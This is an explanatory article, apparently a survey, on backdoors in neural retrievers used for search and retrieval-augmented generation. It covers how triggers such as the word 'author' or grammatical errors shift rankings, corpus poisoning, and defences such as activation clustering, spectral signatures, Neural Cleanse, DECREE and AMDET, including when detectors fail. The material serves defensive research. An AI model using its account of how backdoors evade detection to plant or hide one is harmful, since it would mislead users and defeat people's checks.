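# Backdoor detection and purification in neural retrievers

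## How a retriever can carry a backdoor

A neural retriever finds documents for a question by turning the question and every document in a collection into vectors (lists of numbers), then returning the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. Web search uses such models, as does retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from the retrieved passages.

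A retriever with a backdoor behaves normally until a question contains a trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or a pattern such as a grammatical mistake. It then returns the wrong documents. Those documents may be sound, and the person asking the question doesn't have to know that the trigger exists. Defenders can use detection, which looks for signs of a backdoor without changing the model, and purification, which changes the model's parameters to try to remove one. Both have to work on the mechanism a retriever uses to rank documents.

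### From a question to a ranked list

Search systems long relied on matching words. BM25, the standard formula for this, struggles when the question and answer use different words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the useful passage contains the word "villain".

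Their dense retriever has two neural networks. The query encoder f turns an input x into a vector, and the document encoder g does the same for a document d. The score of the pair is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results):

s(x, d) = f(x) · g(d)

Document vectors do not depend on the query, so a system computes them once and stores them in an index. When a query arrives, the system runs only the query encoder. It then returns the K documents with the highest scores, a step called top-K selection. Karpukhin and colleagues used vectors of 768 numbers and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

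Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show what a trigger does. Suppose the index holds documents A and B, and only A answers the question.

| Query vector | Score of A (0.9, 0.436) | Score of B (0.2, 0.98) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean query (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.20 | A |
| Same query with trigger (0.3, 0.954) | 0.69 | 0.995 | B |

The documents and their stored vectors are unchanged; only the query's vector has moved. A still scores a fairly high 0.69, but B now scores higher and takes first place. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) explains the general point in terms of margins. If every score rises or falls by the same amount, the retrieved set stays the same. A backdoor has to change the gap between documents, here from +0.70 to −0.31, by enough to move one of them into or out of the top K.

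The encoders acquire their geometry through contrastive training, which Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, describe as the dominant approach. Each training example pairs a query with a relevant document, d⁺, and with several irrelevant ones, the negatives. Training adjusts the encoders so as to lower this loss:

L = −log [ exp(s(x, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x, d)/τ) ]

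The sum runs over d⁺ and all the negatives. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the correct document, d⁺, so the loss is small when d⁺ scores well above the negatives. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in score affect this probability.

Suppose A is the correct document, B is the only negative, and τ = 0.1. The clean query then gives A a probability of 0.999, so the loss is near zero. The triggered query gives A a probability of only 0.04, so the loss is 3.1. Training would soon correct such a large error if the training set paired the triggered query with its correct document. But if no training example contains the trigger, the error never enters the loss, and training does not directly correct it.

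### What a retriever backdoor does

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify samples containing a trigger. Because a retriever ranks rather than classifies, a retriever backdoor is a learned association that changes rankings when a trigger is present and leaves ordinary rankings intact. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, points out that an attacker needs the model both to do well on clean inputs and to misbehave reliably on triggered ones.

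A targeted backdoor promotes a chosen document, while an untargeted one replaces useful documents in the results with any irrelevant passages. Xu and colleagues built both kinds for agentic search, along with a variant that prolongs the search. In agentic search, a language model reads the retrieved passages and then either answers or sends another query. Their system includes the user's original question with each new query, so a trigger in the question is present in every round.

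### A compromised model and a compromised corpus

A sound retriever can also return bad results if its collection contains bad documents. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) planted passages written to score highly, without altering the retrievers. With up to 500 such passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack succeeded more than half the time even against the most resistant retrievers. The remedy is to find and delete the passages, since the model contains no backdoor for purification to remove.

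The attacks of Xu and colleagues compromise only the retriever. The corpus is clean and every returned document is authentic, so an audit of the collection would find nothing. Other attacks need both a retriever with a learned weakness and planted passages that exploit it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the document collection and the retriever as separate attack surfaces in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*.

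A backdoor can reach a retriever by two main routes. Someone may slip altered examples into the developer's training data, or the developer may download a checkpoint (a file of trained parameters) that already contains the backdoor. Developers often download checkpoints because training a retriever is expensive. When looking for a backdoor, a developer who trained the model can go back to the training data, but one who downloaded it usually has only the parameters. NIST calls the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

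### Why ordinary quality checks miss it

Question-answering systems are commonly scored with F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. If the reference is "Pavia Cathedral" and the system answers "cathedral of Pavia", two of the three words in the answer are in the reference, and both words of the reference are in the answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two fractions, 2/3 and 1, which is 80%. Clean F1 is the average over questions without the trigger, and triggered F1 is the average over questions with it.

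Xu and colleagues measured both for two public retrievers, E5 and Contriever, using 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents. The results below are for an untargeted backdoor triggered by inserting the word "author".

| Questions and retriever | F1, original retriever | Clean F1, backdoored | Triggered F1, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
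| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.51 | 53.99 | 25.62 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 51.01 | 51.10 | 26.58 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.21 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 70.28 | 69.98 | 46.79 |

Across these and two further triggers, the word "how" and a pair of hash signs, the backdoor changed clean F1 by at most 1.92 points, and that largest change was an improvement. The trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points on the same checkpoint. A developer comparing the two retrievers on a standard test would have no reason to prefer the one without the backdoor.

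Test sets sometimes contain the trigger by accident. When Xu and colleagues took 90 unmodified questions in which the word "author" occurs naturally, F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retrievers than with the originals. But such questions make up only 0.8% of TriviaQA, so a loss of 26 points on them lowers the overall average by about 0.2, which is too little to notice beside the ordinary differences between two checkpoints. A trigger made of hash signs would hardly ever appear by accident. As NIST observes, monitoring standard metrics usually exposes poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs. It misses a backdoor because the damage is confined to inputs that contain the trigger.

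The targeted backdoor promoted an existing Wikipedia passage about Pavia Cathedral. With the trigger present, the retriever returned that passage in the top three for 99.8% to 100% of questions in every round of the search, and F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points. The agent searched for almost one extra round on average but did not recover the lost quality. The backdoor was not perfectly concealed, because the passage also appeared for 1.8% to 2.7% of clean questions, while the original retriever had never returned it for them. A defender who thought to tally the documents that keep turning up for unrelated questions might catch this, but a tally would not expose an untargeted backdoor, which promotes no particular document.

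At its strongest setting, the variant that prolongs the search made triggered questions take 78% to 88% more rounds, which costs the operator money, and lowered F1 by 24 to 29 points.

The usual measure for backdoors that promote particular content is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the retriever returns the attacker's content. If 104 of 200 triggered queries return at least one attacker's passage in the top five results, the top-five attack success rate is 52%. The rate depends on K, the number of top results counted, because a longer list is more likely to include an attacker's passage.

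*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used 27 types of grammatical error found in real learners' essays as triggers, so a user who types carelessly can set off the backdoor. On clean Natural Questions queries, the backdoored retriever found a correct passage in its top five 67.37% of the time, compared with 68.50% for a clean retriever, and both returned an attacker's passage for 0.53% of queries. When the queries contained errors, the backdoored retriever's attack success rate rose to 18.92%. Across five question sets, that rate ranged from 8.79% to 52.22% for the top five passages and from 31% to 74% for the top fifty.

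The attacker's passages made up only 0.048% of the corpus (10,000 of 21 million), but Long and colleagues had also altered 20% of the training examples. Correct retrieval on Natural Questions fell to 47.89% when queries contained grammatical errors. Their main comparison doesn't include a clean retriever tested on the same ungrammatical queries, so some of that drop may be due to the bad grammar itself.

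They also found that the choice of negatives used in training affects how well the attack works. Negatives can come from other examples in the same training batch, or BM25 can supply "hard" negatives that resemble the right answer. Hard negatives generally make for a better retriever, according to Wischounig and colleagues. But on the WebQuestions set, training with hard negatives alone raised the top-five attack success rate to 59.94%, from 12.50% with a mixture of the two. It also raised the share of clean queries that returned an attacker's passage to 14.47%, enough that a routine inspection of results could well reveal the backdoor.

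### What differs from a classifier

Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers. Over 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images with ten classes each. Having only ten classes makes defence much easier, because a defender can sort the training data by label and look for odd items within each group, or check each label as a possible backdoor target.

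A retriever has no class labels, so a backdoor can target anything in the index, and the Wikipedia index contains 21 million passages. If the backdoor is untargeted, two triggered queries can return two different irrelevant passages. A defence that searches for a single output shared by all triggered queries may therefore not find one.

Also, the retriever outputs a ranking, so the harm done by a shift in a query vector depends on the other documents in the collection. The same shift may push the useful document from first place to second in one collection and out of the top three in another. In agentic search, the competing documents change whenever the agent rewrites its query. Even if an attack manipulates the ranking, the agent may still answer correctly by ignoring an irrelevant passage, finding the evidence in a later round or relying on what it learned in training. A high attack success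 rate therefore may not lower triggered F1, so a defender needs to measure both.

### Three questions for a detector

A defender who suspects a backdoor can check whether an input is triggered, whether a training item is poisoned, or whether the model is backdoored. Surveys of existing defences in *DeBackdoor* (2025) and *TED++* (2025) group detection methods in a similar way. Each check requires different material.

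| Question | What the defender examines | What a positive answer permits |
|---|---|---|
| Is this input triggered? | Queries sent to the model | Blocking the query |
| Is this training item poisoned? | The training data | Removing the item and retraining |
| Is this model backdoored? | The parameters or behaviour of the model | Rejecting or purifying the model |

A method that ranks inputs by suspicion will put some input at the top even when the model is clean, so a high score for one query does not show that the model has a backdoor. Xu and colleagues tested detectors only on inputs, and they state that the results do not show whether a whole model has a backdoor.

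Those tests, like many others, use AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one. Suppose two triggered inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean inputs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The triggered input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. An AUROC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than chance. An AUROC near 0% also means nearly perfect separation, but with the clean inputs scoring higher.

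Separation, written Δ, allows for that reversal. It is the average distance of AUROC from 50 over repeated runs. If one run gives 80 and another gives 20, the mean AUROC is 50, which looks like failure, but Δ is 30. The measure suits a researcher who wants to know whether any trace of the backdoor remains. It somewhat overstates how well the detector would work in practice, because a defender would not know which runs had reversed scores. Even a score unrelated to the trigger would have a Δ above zero by chance. Its expected value is about 8 when only 8 of 1,000 questions are triggered, as in one of Xu and colleagues' two test sets, and about 4 with 30 triggered questions, as in the other.

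A defender must choose a threshold to act on a score. Recall is the share of triggered inputs (or poisoned items) that the detector flags. If 7 out of 10 exceed the threshold, recall is 70%. A detector can reach 100% by flagging everything, so recall means little without the number of false alarms. If 8 questions in 1,000 contain the trigger and the detector flags 5% of the clean ones, the defender will have to sort through about 50 false alarms to find at most 8 triggered questions.

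## Detectors that look for unusual groups of embeddings

A trigger changes a retriever's results by moving the query's embedding, the vector the model produces for it. Activation clustering looks for this movement by checking whether some embeddings form a separate group, and the spectral signatures method by checking whether some lie unusually far out along one direction. Researchers designed both to find poisoned items in the training data of classifiers, where every item has a label, but a retriever's queries have no labels.

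### Activation clustering

Suppose the training data of a traffic-sign classifier contains stop signs with a sticker on them, mislabelled as speed limits. The trained network gives the same label to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker, but for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the difference should show in the last hidden layer, the numbers the network computes just before it picks a label. Their method has four steps:

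1. Train the network on the untrusted data and record the last hidden layer's output for every training item.
2. Sort the items by label.
3. Compress each item's numbers to ten dimensions, because distances become less informative when there are very many dimensions.
4. Split the items under each label into two clusters with k-means. This procedure places two centres, assigns each item to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the clusters settle.

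On MNIST, with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation depends on what the network has learned. The method also made no errors on a set of film reviews in which 10% of one class was poisoned.

But k-means returns two clusters even when all the data is clean, so the defender needs a further test to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three. The simplest compares the sizes of the clusters. Another uses the silhouette score, which is near 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. The third retrains the network without the suspect cluster, has it classify the items left out, and divides the number that get their original label by the number that get the most common other label. These are the results for ten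 classes from three datasets:

| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Ratio after retraining | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |

Only retraining left a wide gap between poisoned and clean classes, and it takes the most computation of the tests. The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlap. One class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both when it was clean and when 30% of it was poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found worse overlap when it applied the silhouette score to backdoors in image models that nobody had deliberately poisoned. Many sets of clean images scored higher than sets that included triggered ones. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible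 Defences* (2021), a trigger as subtle as one changed pixel in CIFAR-10 images can also leave poisoned and clean items poorly separated.

Activation clustering therefore assumes that poisoned items differ from the clean items under the same label more than those clean items differ from one another, and that they make up less than half of the items under that label. Chen and colleagues argue that the first assumption should hold in a classifier because the network has to learn to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs, but not one speed-limit sign from another. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it, the method still separated the poisoned images with 99.9% accuracy.

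### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also work through the training data one label at a time, but they give each item a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. They average the embeddings under a label and subtract that average from each one. Next they find the leading direction v1, the direction along which the centred embeddings vary most. The score of an item with embedding e is

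score(e) = ((e − mean) · v1)²

which is the squared distance from the mean along that direction. The defender sets an upper limit on how many items could be poisoned, removes one and a half times that number from the top of the list, and retrains the network from scratch.

The method works when the poisoned items create the leading direction. In a CIFAR-10 test, Tran and colleagues added poisoned pictures of cars to the images labelled "cat". The largest singular value, which measures the spread along the leading direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The poisoned pictures had produced a single direction that stood out from the natural variation among cats.

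Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the score is sure to work. Let ε be the poisoned fraction and let σ² be a limit on the variance of both the clean and the poisoned group in any direction. The score separates the groups, apart from a fraction of less than ε in each, if

(distance between the two group means)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Rarer poison has to lie further away to guarantee detection. The means must be about 11σ apart at ε = 5% and about 27σ apart at 0.8%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, so the score may work at shorter distances.

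CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per label, and the experiments added 250 or 500 poisoned ones. The removal step often caught all of them. In the worst case in the main results, it missed 57 of 250, but the retrained network misclassified only 2% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. An imperfect detector may therefore be enough for a developer who can retrain the network, which someone with only a downloaded checkpoint cannot do.

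Like clustering, the spectral method can fail when variation among the clean items hides the poison. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a "pets" class, but filtering by the score still removed every poisoned image from that class. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, still calculates a separate mean and leading direction for each label.

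### The same methods without labels

Xu and colleagues adapted both methods to retrievers by treating all queries as one group. They first scaled every query embedding to length 1.

For clustering, they project the embeddings onto at most 50 principal components (the directions of greatest variation) and run k-means with two clusters. They treat the smaller cluster as suspicious. A query's score is its distance from the centre of the larger cluster minus its distance from the centre of the smaller one. For example, distances of 0.9 and 0.3 give a score of 0.6. A positive score means the query is closer to the suspicious cluster's centre. The spectral score uses the same formula as before, but they compute the mean and the leading direction over all the queries together.

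Dropping the labels makes both methods' assumptions harder to meet. The merged classes of pets and digits were varied, but the networks had learned to treat members of the same class alike. Contrastive training ties each query to its own document, so a good retriever should place questions about cathedrals, football and chemistry far apart. That natural spread can dominate both the clusters and the leading direction. Poisoned examples are also rarer. They made up roughly 5% to 33% of the examples with a given label in the classifier experiments, whereas only a few percent of queries, or fewer, may contain a trigger.

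The same difficulty arises with image encoders trained without labels. Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, point out that detection is harder without labels even for a defender who has the poisoned training data. They plotted the embeddings from several backdoored encoders. For two attacks, the triggered images were so clearly separate that they judged any clustering algorithm would find them. For a third, the triggered images blended in with clean images of the target class. A defender looking for a separate group would miss them, even though the encoder still confused them with the target class.

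### When the leading direction misses the trigger

A small calculation shows how the spectral score can fail. Suppose a fraction p of the queries contains the trigger, and the backdoor shifts each of them by a distance d in the same direction. Ignore all other variation in that direction, so that the clean queries sit at 0 and the triggered ones at d. The mean is then pd. The triggered queries lie (1 − p)d from it and the clean ones pd, so the variance is

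p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

The backdoor increases the variance in the direction of the shift by this amount, and the same term appears in Tran and colleagues' proof. Suppose that d = 1 and that clean queries have a variance of 0.02 in some direction at right angles to the shift. This is modest, since the total variance of embeddings of length 1, summed over all dimensions, is at most 1.

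| Share of queries with the trigger | Variance from the backdoor | Natural variance | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.029 | 0.020 | The backdoor's shift |
| 0.8% | 0.008 | 0.020 | Natural variation |

When 3% of queries are triggered, the leading direction is the direction in which the backdoor shifts them. Triggered queries score 0.97², or 0.94, and clean ones score 0.03², or 0.0009, so the scores separate the two groups perfectly. When 0.8% are triggered, the leading direction reflects some ordinary difference between questions. Triggered queries are spread along it like all the others, and AUROC is about 50, even though the backdoor moves each triggered query just as far.

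For the rarer trigger to show up, d would have to be about 1.6, which is a very large shift because two embeddings of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. Collecting more queries at the same proportion does not help, because the variance depends on p and not on the number of queries. A defender would do better to examine a subset in which the trigger is more common, but choosing one requires some idea of what the trigger is.

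### One thousand questions, two hundred runs

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning. The trigger was the word "author". They chose the sample so that 30 questions already contained it as a separate word, the same 3% as in the full dataset, and did not insert it into any others. None of the questions were in the backdoor's training data.

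In each run, they drew 128 questions at random, regardless of which contained the trigger, and fitted the detector to these questions only. Fitting means finding the principal components and the two cluster centres for clustering, and the leading direction for the spectral score. They then scored the other 872 questions, and only afterwards used the hidden labels showing which questions contained "author" to calculate AUROC. They repeated this 200 times with different random draws to get the separation, Δ.

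On average, a draw of 128 questions contains about four triggered ones and leaves 26 to be scored. The detectors had access to the query embeddings but were never told the trigger. These are the separations for the two kinds of backdoor:

| Detector | Δ, untargeted backdoor | Δ, targeted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 46.53 | 40.39 |
| Activation clustering | 41.22 | 35.29 |

Chance would give about 4 and perfect separation 50, so both detectors picked up a strong signal from both backdoors, even without labels. The targeted backdoor was harder to detect, which is a little surprising because one might expect queries that all lead to the same document to form a tighter group than queries that lead to many different ones. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference, and it may not hold in general because there was only one backdoored model of each kind.

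They also ran the test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, of which only 8 (0.8%) contained "author". The calculation above suggests that the spectral score could fail at this proportion, but its Δ for the untargeted backdoor was still 44.29. With so few triggered questions, about a third of the random draws would contain none. If the spectral score had done no better than chance in those runs, its average Δ could not have exceeded about 36. So it must have separated the triggered questions even in runs where none of them had helped determine the leading direction.

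There are at least two possible reasons. The backdoor may have moved triggered questions far out along a direction in which ordinary questions also vary. Or the questions may have been unusual to begin with. A question containing the word "author" is probably about a book, and a retriever without a backdoor might also group such questions together. Xu and colleagues report no detector scores for the original retrievers, so their results cannot show how much of the separation comes from the backdoor.

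### When the score is reversed

Clustering had a mean AUROC of 70.02 on the same TriviaQA questions, which is 20.02 above chance, but its Δ was 32.46. Δ is larger than 20.02 because the scores were reversed in some runs, which lowers the mean AUROC but adds to Δ.

Suppose AUROC was 32.46 points away from 50 in every run, either 82.46 or 17.54. A mean of 70.02 would then require about 38 of the 200 runs (19%) to be reversed. The real distances must have varied, but AUROC can't be more than 50 points away from 50, so at least 25 runs were reversed.

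Treating the smaller cluster as suspicious can easily produce such reversals. A random draw of 128 TriviaQA questions contains about one with the trigger, so k-means will usually divide the questions by some ordinary difference, such as whether they are about people or places. One draw may contain 60 questions about people and 68 about places, and the next may contain 68 and 60. If the triggered questions resemble those about people, they will get high scores after the first draw and low scores after the second, even though the retriever and its backdoor have not changed.

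Since a defender cannot tell which runs are reversed, the mean AUROC is a better guide to practical performance than 50 + Δ, which assumes that someone has put every run the right way round. Xu and colleagues give both figures for some of their tests:

| Detector, backdoor and questions | Mean AUROC | 50 + Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, untargeted, TriviaQA | 70.02 | 82.46 |
| Clustering, targeted, MuSiQue | 68.14 | 85.29 |
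| Spectral, targeted, MuSiQue | 82.32 | 90.39 |

The spectral score can also be reversed, although it doesn't depend on choosing the smaller cluster. Queries score high if they lie far from the mean, on either side, along the leading direction. If that direction reflects natural variation and the triggered queries happen to lie near the mean, they will score lower than most clean ones. This must have happened in at least 17 of the 200 runs for the targeted backdoor.

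A defender could flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, but this would cause more false alarms. Someone with a few queries known to contain the trigger could check whether high or low scores indicate a backdoor, but they would then have little need for the detector.

### Looking for poisoned code snippets

Li and colleagues also tested activation clustering and spectral signatures, and their results look almost like the reverse of Xu and colleagues' results. Their retriever searches a collection of about 22,000 Python snippets, and a language model uses the results to write new code. The attack combines a backdoored retriever with a few vulnerable snippets planted in the collection. The detectors examined the snippets' embeddings and tried to pick out the planted ones.

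The study covers two earlier attacks, DeadCode and BadCode, and the researchers' own, VenomRACG. Each attack was aimed separately at queries containing one of three common words, which gives the following ranges:

| Attack | Recall, activation clustering | Recall, spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| DeadCode | 61% to 95% | 2% to 15% |
| BadCode | 72% to 82% | 4% to 6% |
| VenomRACG | 55% to 75% | 0% |

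In the tests of Xu and colleagues the spectral score did better than clustering, while here it found almost nothing. But the two studies were looking for different things:

| | Xu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items examined | Questions | Code snippets in the collection |
| Items to find | Questions that contain the trigger word | Planted vulnerable snippets |
| Share of such items | 3% or 0.8% | Under 0.05% in the main experiments |
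| Measure | AUROC and Δ, which need no threshold | Recall, which depends on a threshold |

The low proportion of poisoned snippets may be enough to explain why the spectral score fails against VenomRACG. Li and colleagues planted ten snippets in the main experiments. By the formula above, shifting ten out of 22,000 snippets by a distance of 1 adds a variance of only 0.00045, which almost any natural difference between snippets would exceed. For the two earlier attacks, they increased the number of planted snippets until the attacks were about as effective as their own. The recall figures for different attacks therefore come from different amounts of poison.

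They conclude that VenomRACG is consistently harder for clustering to detect than the earlier attacks. That was true for two of the three words, but for the third, "get", clustering found 75% of the VenomRACG snippets, compared with 61% for DeadCode and 72% for BadCode. Each percentage is an average over two versions of the attack. If the detection test also used ten VenomRACG snippets, the sample is so small that finding one more snippet would raise the average by five points.

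A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues report recall without a false-positive rate. Clustering always produces a smaller cluster, and in Chen and colleagues' clean classes it held between 30% and 47% of the items. If it held 40% of the snippets here, flagging them all would catch about 40% of the planted ones by chance, along with nearly 9,000 harmless ones. A recall of 55% would then be only slightly better than picking snippets at random.

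The spectral method may have flagged far fewer. Under Tran and colleagues' original rule, a defender who expects ten poisoned snippets removes the 15 with the highest scores. Fifteen snippets picked at random from 22,000 would almost never include a planted one, so even 15% recall under such a rule would be well above chance. One cannot tell which detector was better without knowing how many snippets each flagged. Li and colleagues ran into this problem with a third detector, which inspects tokens. It flagged the same tokens in a clean collection as in a poisoned one, and caught some planted snippets only by coincidence.

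Deleting every planted snippet would not remove the backdoor, because the retriever would keep the association it had learned, and new snippets could exploit it.

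## Detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger

Trigger inversion can start from clean inputs alone, whereas clustering and spectral signatures need a set of inputs in which some contain the trigger. The defender adds a candidate trigger to clean inputs and optimises it until the model behaves as if triggered. If a very small addition has this effect on almost any input, the model may have a backdoor. The defender needs the model's parameters to calculate each adjustment.

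### One search for each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, designed their method for image classifiers. The defender has the trained network and some correctly labelled images, but not the training data. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

Where m is 0, the pixel of the original image x stays as it was. Where m is 1, the pattern covers it completely. The procedure has three steps:

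1. Choose a label and search for the smallest trigger that makes the network give this label to images from every other class.
2. Repeat the search for every label.
3. Compare the sizes of the triggers, and flag a label whose trigger is far smaller than the rest.

Making a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign normally requires changing much of the image. But if a sticker is the trigger for "speed limit", adding the sticker is enough, so the smallest trigger for that label can't be larger than the sticker. A detector can therefore search for the smallest trigger for each label and compare their sizes. If nine out of ten labels need 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

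The defender compares the labels with one another, so they don't need a clean network for reference, but most of the labels must be free of backdoors. Wang, Yao and colleagues note that the search may return a trigger slightly smaller than the planted one, or different from it. This doesn't matter if the defender only wants to detect the backdoor.

Clean networks can also have labels that are unusually easy to reach. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean image models in TrojAI, a competition in detecting backdoored models. The paper's method removed 78% to 100% of these false alarms, but false negatives rose by up to 30%.

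### Searching for words

A search can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the output moves in the right direction, but there are no such small steps between words like "author" and "river". *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) names this lack of small steps and the size of the search space as the main obstacles in text. Trying every possible trigger is impractical because a language model may have a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives over 3 quadrillion possible triggers of three tokens (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CSO-LLM*).

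Because tokens are discrete, defenders usually search for the trigger using a continuous relaxation. They search over the vectors that a language model looks up for its input tokens, rather than over the tokens themselves. The search can move gradually between vectors, although most of the points on the way do not correspond to any word. The defender then has to translate the result back into words, for example by finding the tokens with the nearest vectors.

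PICCOLO searches in this continuous space, then applies a "word discriminativity analysis", which checks how sharply the model distinguishes inputs with the suspected words from inputs without them. PICCOLO still relies on a classifier's labels. According to *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (2024), detectors that reconstruct triggers or internal features are also rather sensitive to the model's architecture and to the task.

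### Encoders have no classes

A retriever has no class labels, so a defender would have to search for a trigger separately for every passage in the index, and could still miss an untargeted backdoor.

In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem with an image encoder whose backdoor gave any triggered picture almost the same vector as a picture of the digit one. They trained three classifiers on this encoder and ran Neural Cleanse on each. Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index, which measures how far the trigger reconstructed for one label stands out from those for the other labels. A value above 2 indicates a backdoor. The index was 2.18 for a classifier of digits, 1.23 for one of everyday objects and 1.49 for one of traffic signs. All three used the same backdoored encoder, but the scan detected the backdoor only when the classifier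 had a label for the backdoor's target.

Their own detector, DECREE, does not need a target. It relies on the fact that a targeted backdoor gives triggered inputs nearly the same embedding, whatever they show. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. These are the averages among 1,024 random images:

| Encoder | Without trigger | With trigger |
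|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

DECREE therefore searches for the smallest trigger that raises the average similarity between the embeddings of different images above 0.99. The search doesn't use a label or a target. If the trigger takes up less than 10% of the image, DECREE flags the encoder.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. It caught 330 of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two clean ones. It took about 15 to 20 seconds per encoder and also worked with images from a dataset not used in training. The triggers it reconstructed were often much smaller than the real ones. For a white square covering 9.8% of the image, it reconstructed a trigger covering only 3.7%.

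The three missed encoders all had a backdoor that targeted text, tying the trigger to a set of captions, such as "a photo of a…" and "a blurry photo of the…", instead of to one picture. Feng and colleagues explain that this leaves the triggered embeddings less concentrated. An untargeted retriever backdoor could be even harder to detect for the same reason, because it sends different queries to different passages.

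The test also favoured strong backdoors. For backdoors that targeted an image, Feng and colleagues included only encoders with an attack success rate of at least 99%. In additional tests, DECREE missed an attack that succeeded less than 10% of the time and another whose trigger was spread over the whole image. Feng and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade DECREE. One raised the size of the reconstructed trigger to 14%, above the threshold, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. DECREE does not handle text triggers.

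### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed AMDET, which detects text triggers in the text encoders of vision-language models such as CLIP. These models place pictures and captions in the same vector space. The text encoder produces an output vector for each token of a caption. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger makes these vectors unusually alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. The model's attention concentrates on the trigger, so the rest of the caption has little influence.

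AMDET inserts an adjustable vector v at the start of each caption and looks for the v that minimises

−(similarity among the token outputs) + λ · (similarity to the suspect model's output without v) + γ · (similarity to the anchor model's output with v)

λ and γ weight the last two terms. The anchor is a related model that the defender trusts, such as the official CLIP. A good candidate makes the tokens alike, changes the caption's meaning, and affects the suspect model and the anchor differently.

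This search can succeed even on a clean model. In OpenAI's official CLIP, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a vector that made an image generator produce nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the caption. They call this a natural backdoor feature. To rule out such cases, AMDET also checks how the quantity being minimised changes when v changes slightly. Around a planted backdoor, this quantity tends to form a smooth, symmetrical basin, while around a natural feature its surface is irregular.

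The main test covered 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 clean ones that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning. The backdoored models had triggers of 1 to 15 tokens. Precision is the share of flagged models that really had a backdoor:

| Model family | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% to 92% | 87% to 88% |
| LongCLIP | 95% to 98% | 88% |
| SigLIP | 79% to 80% | 100% |

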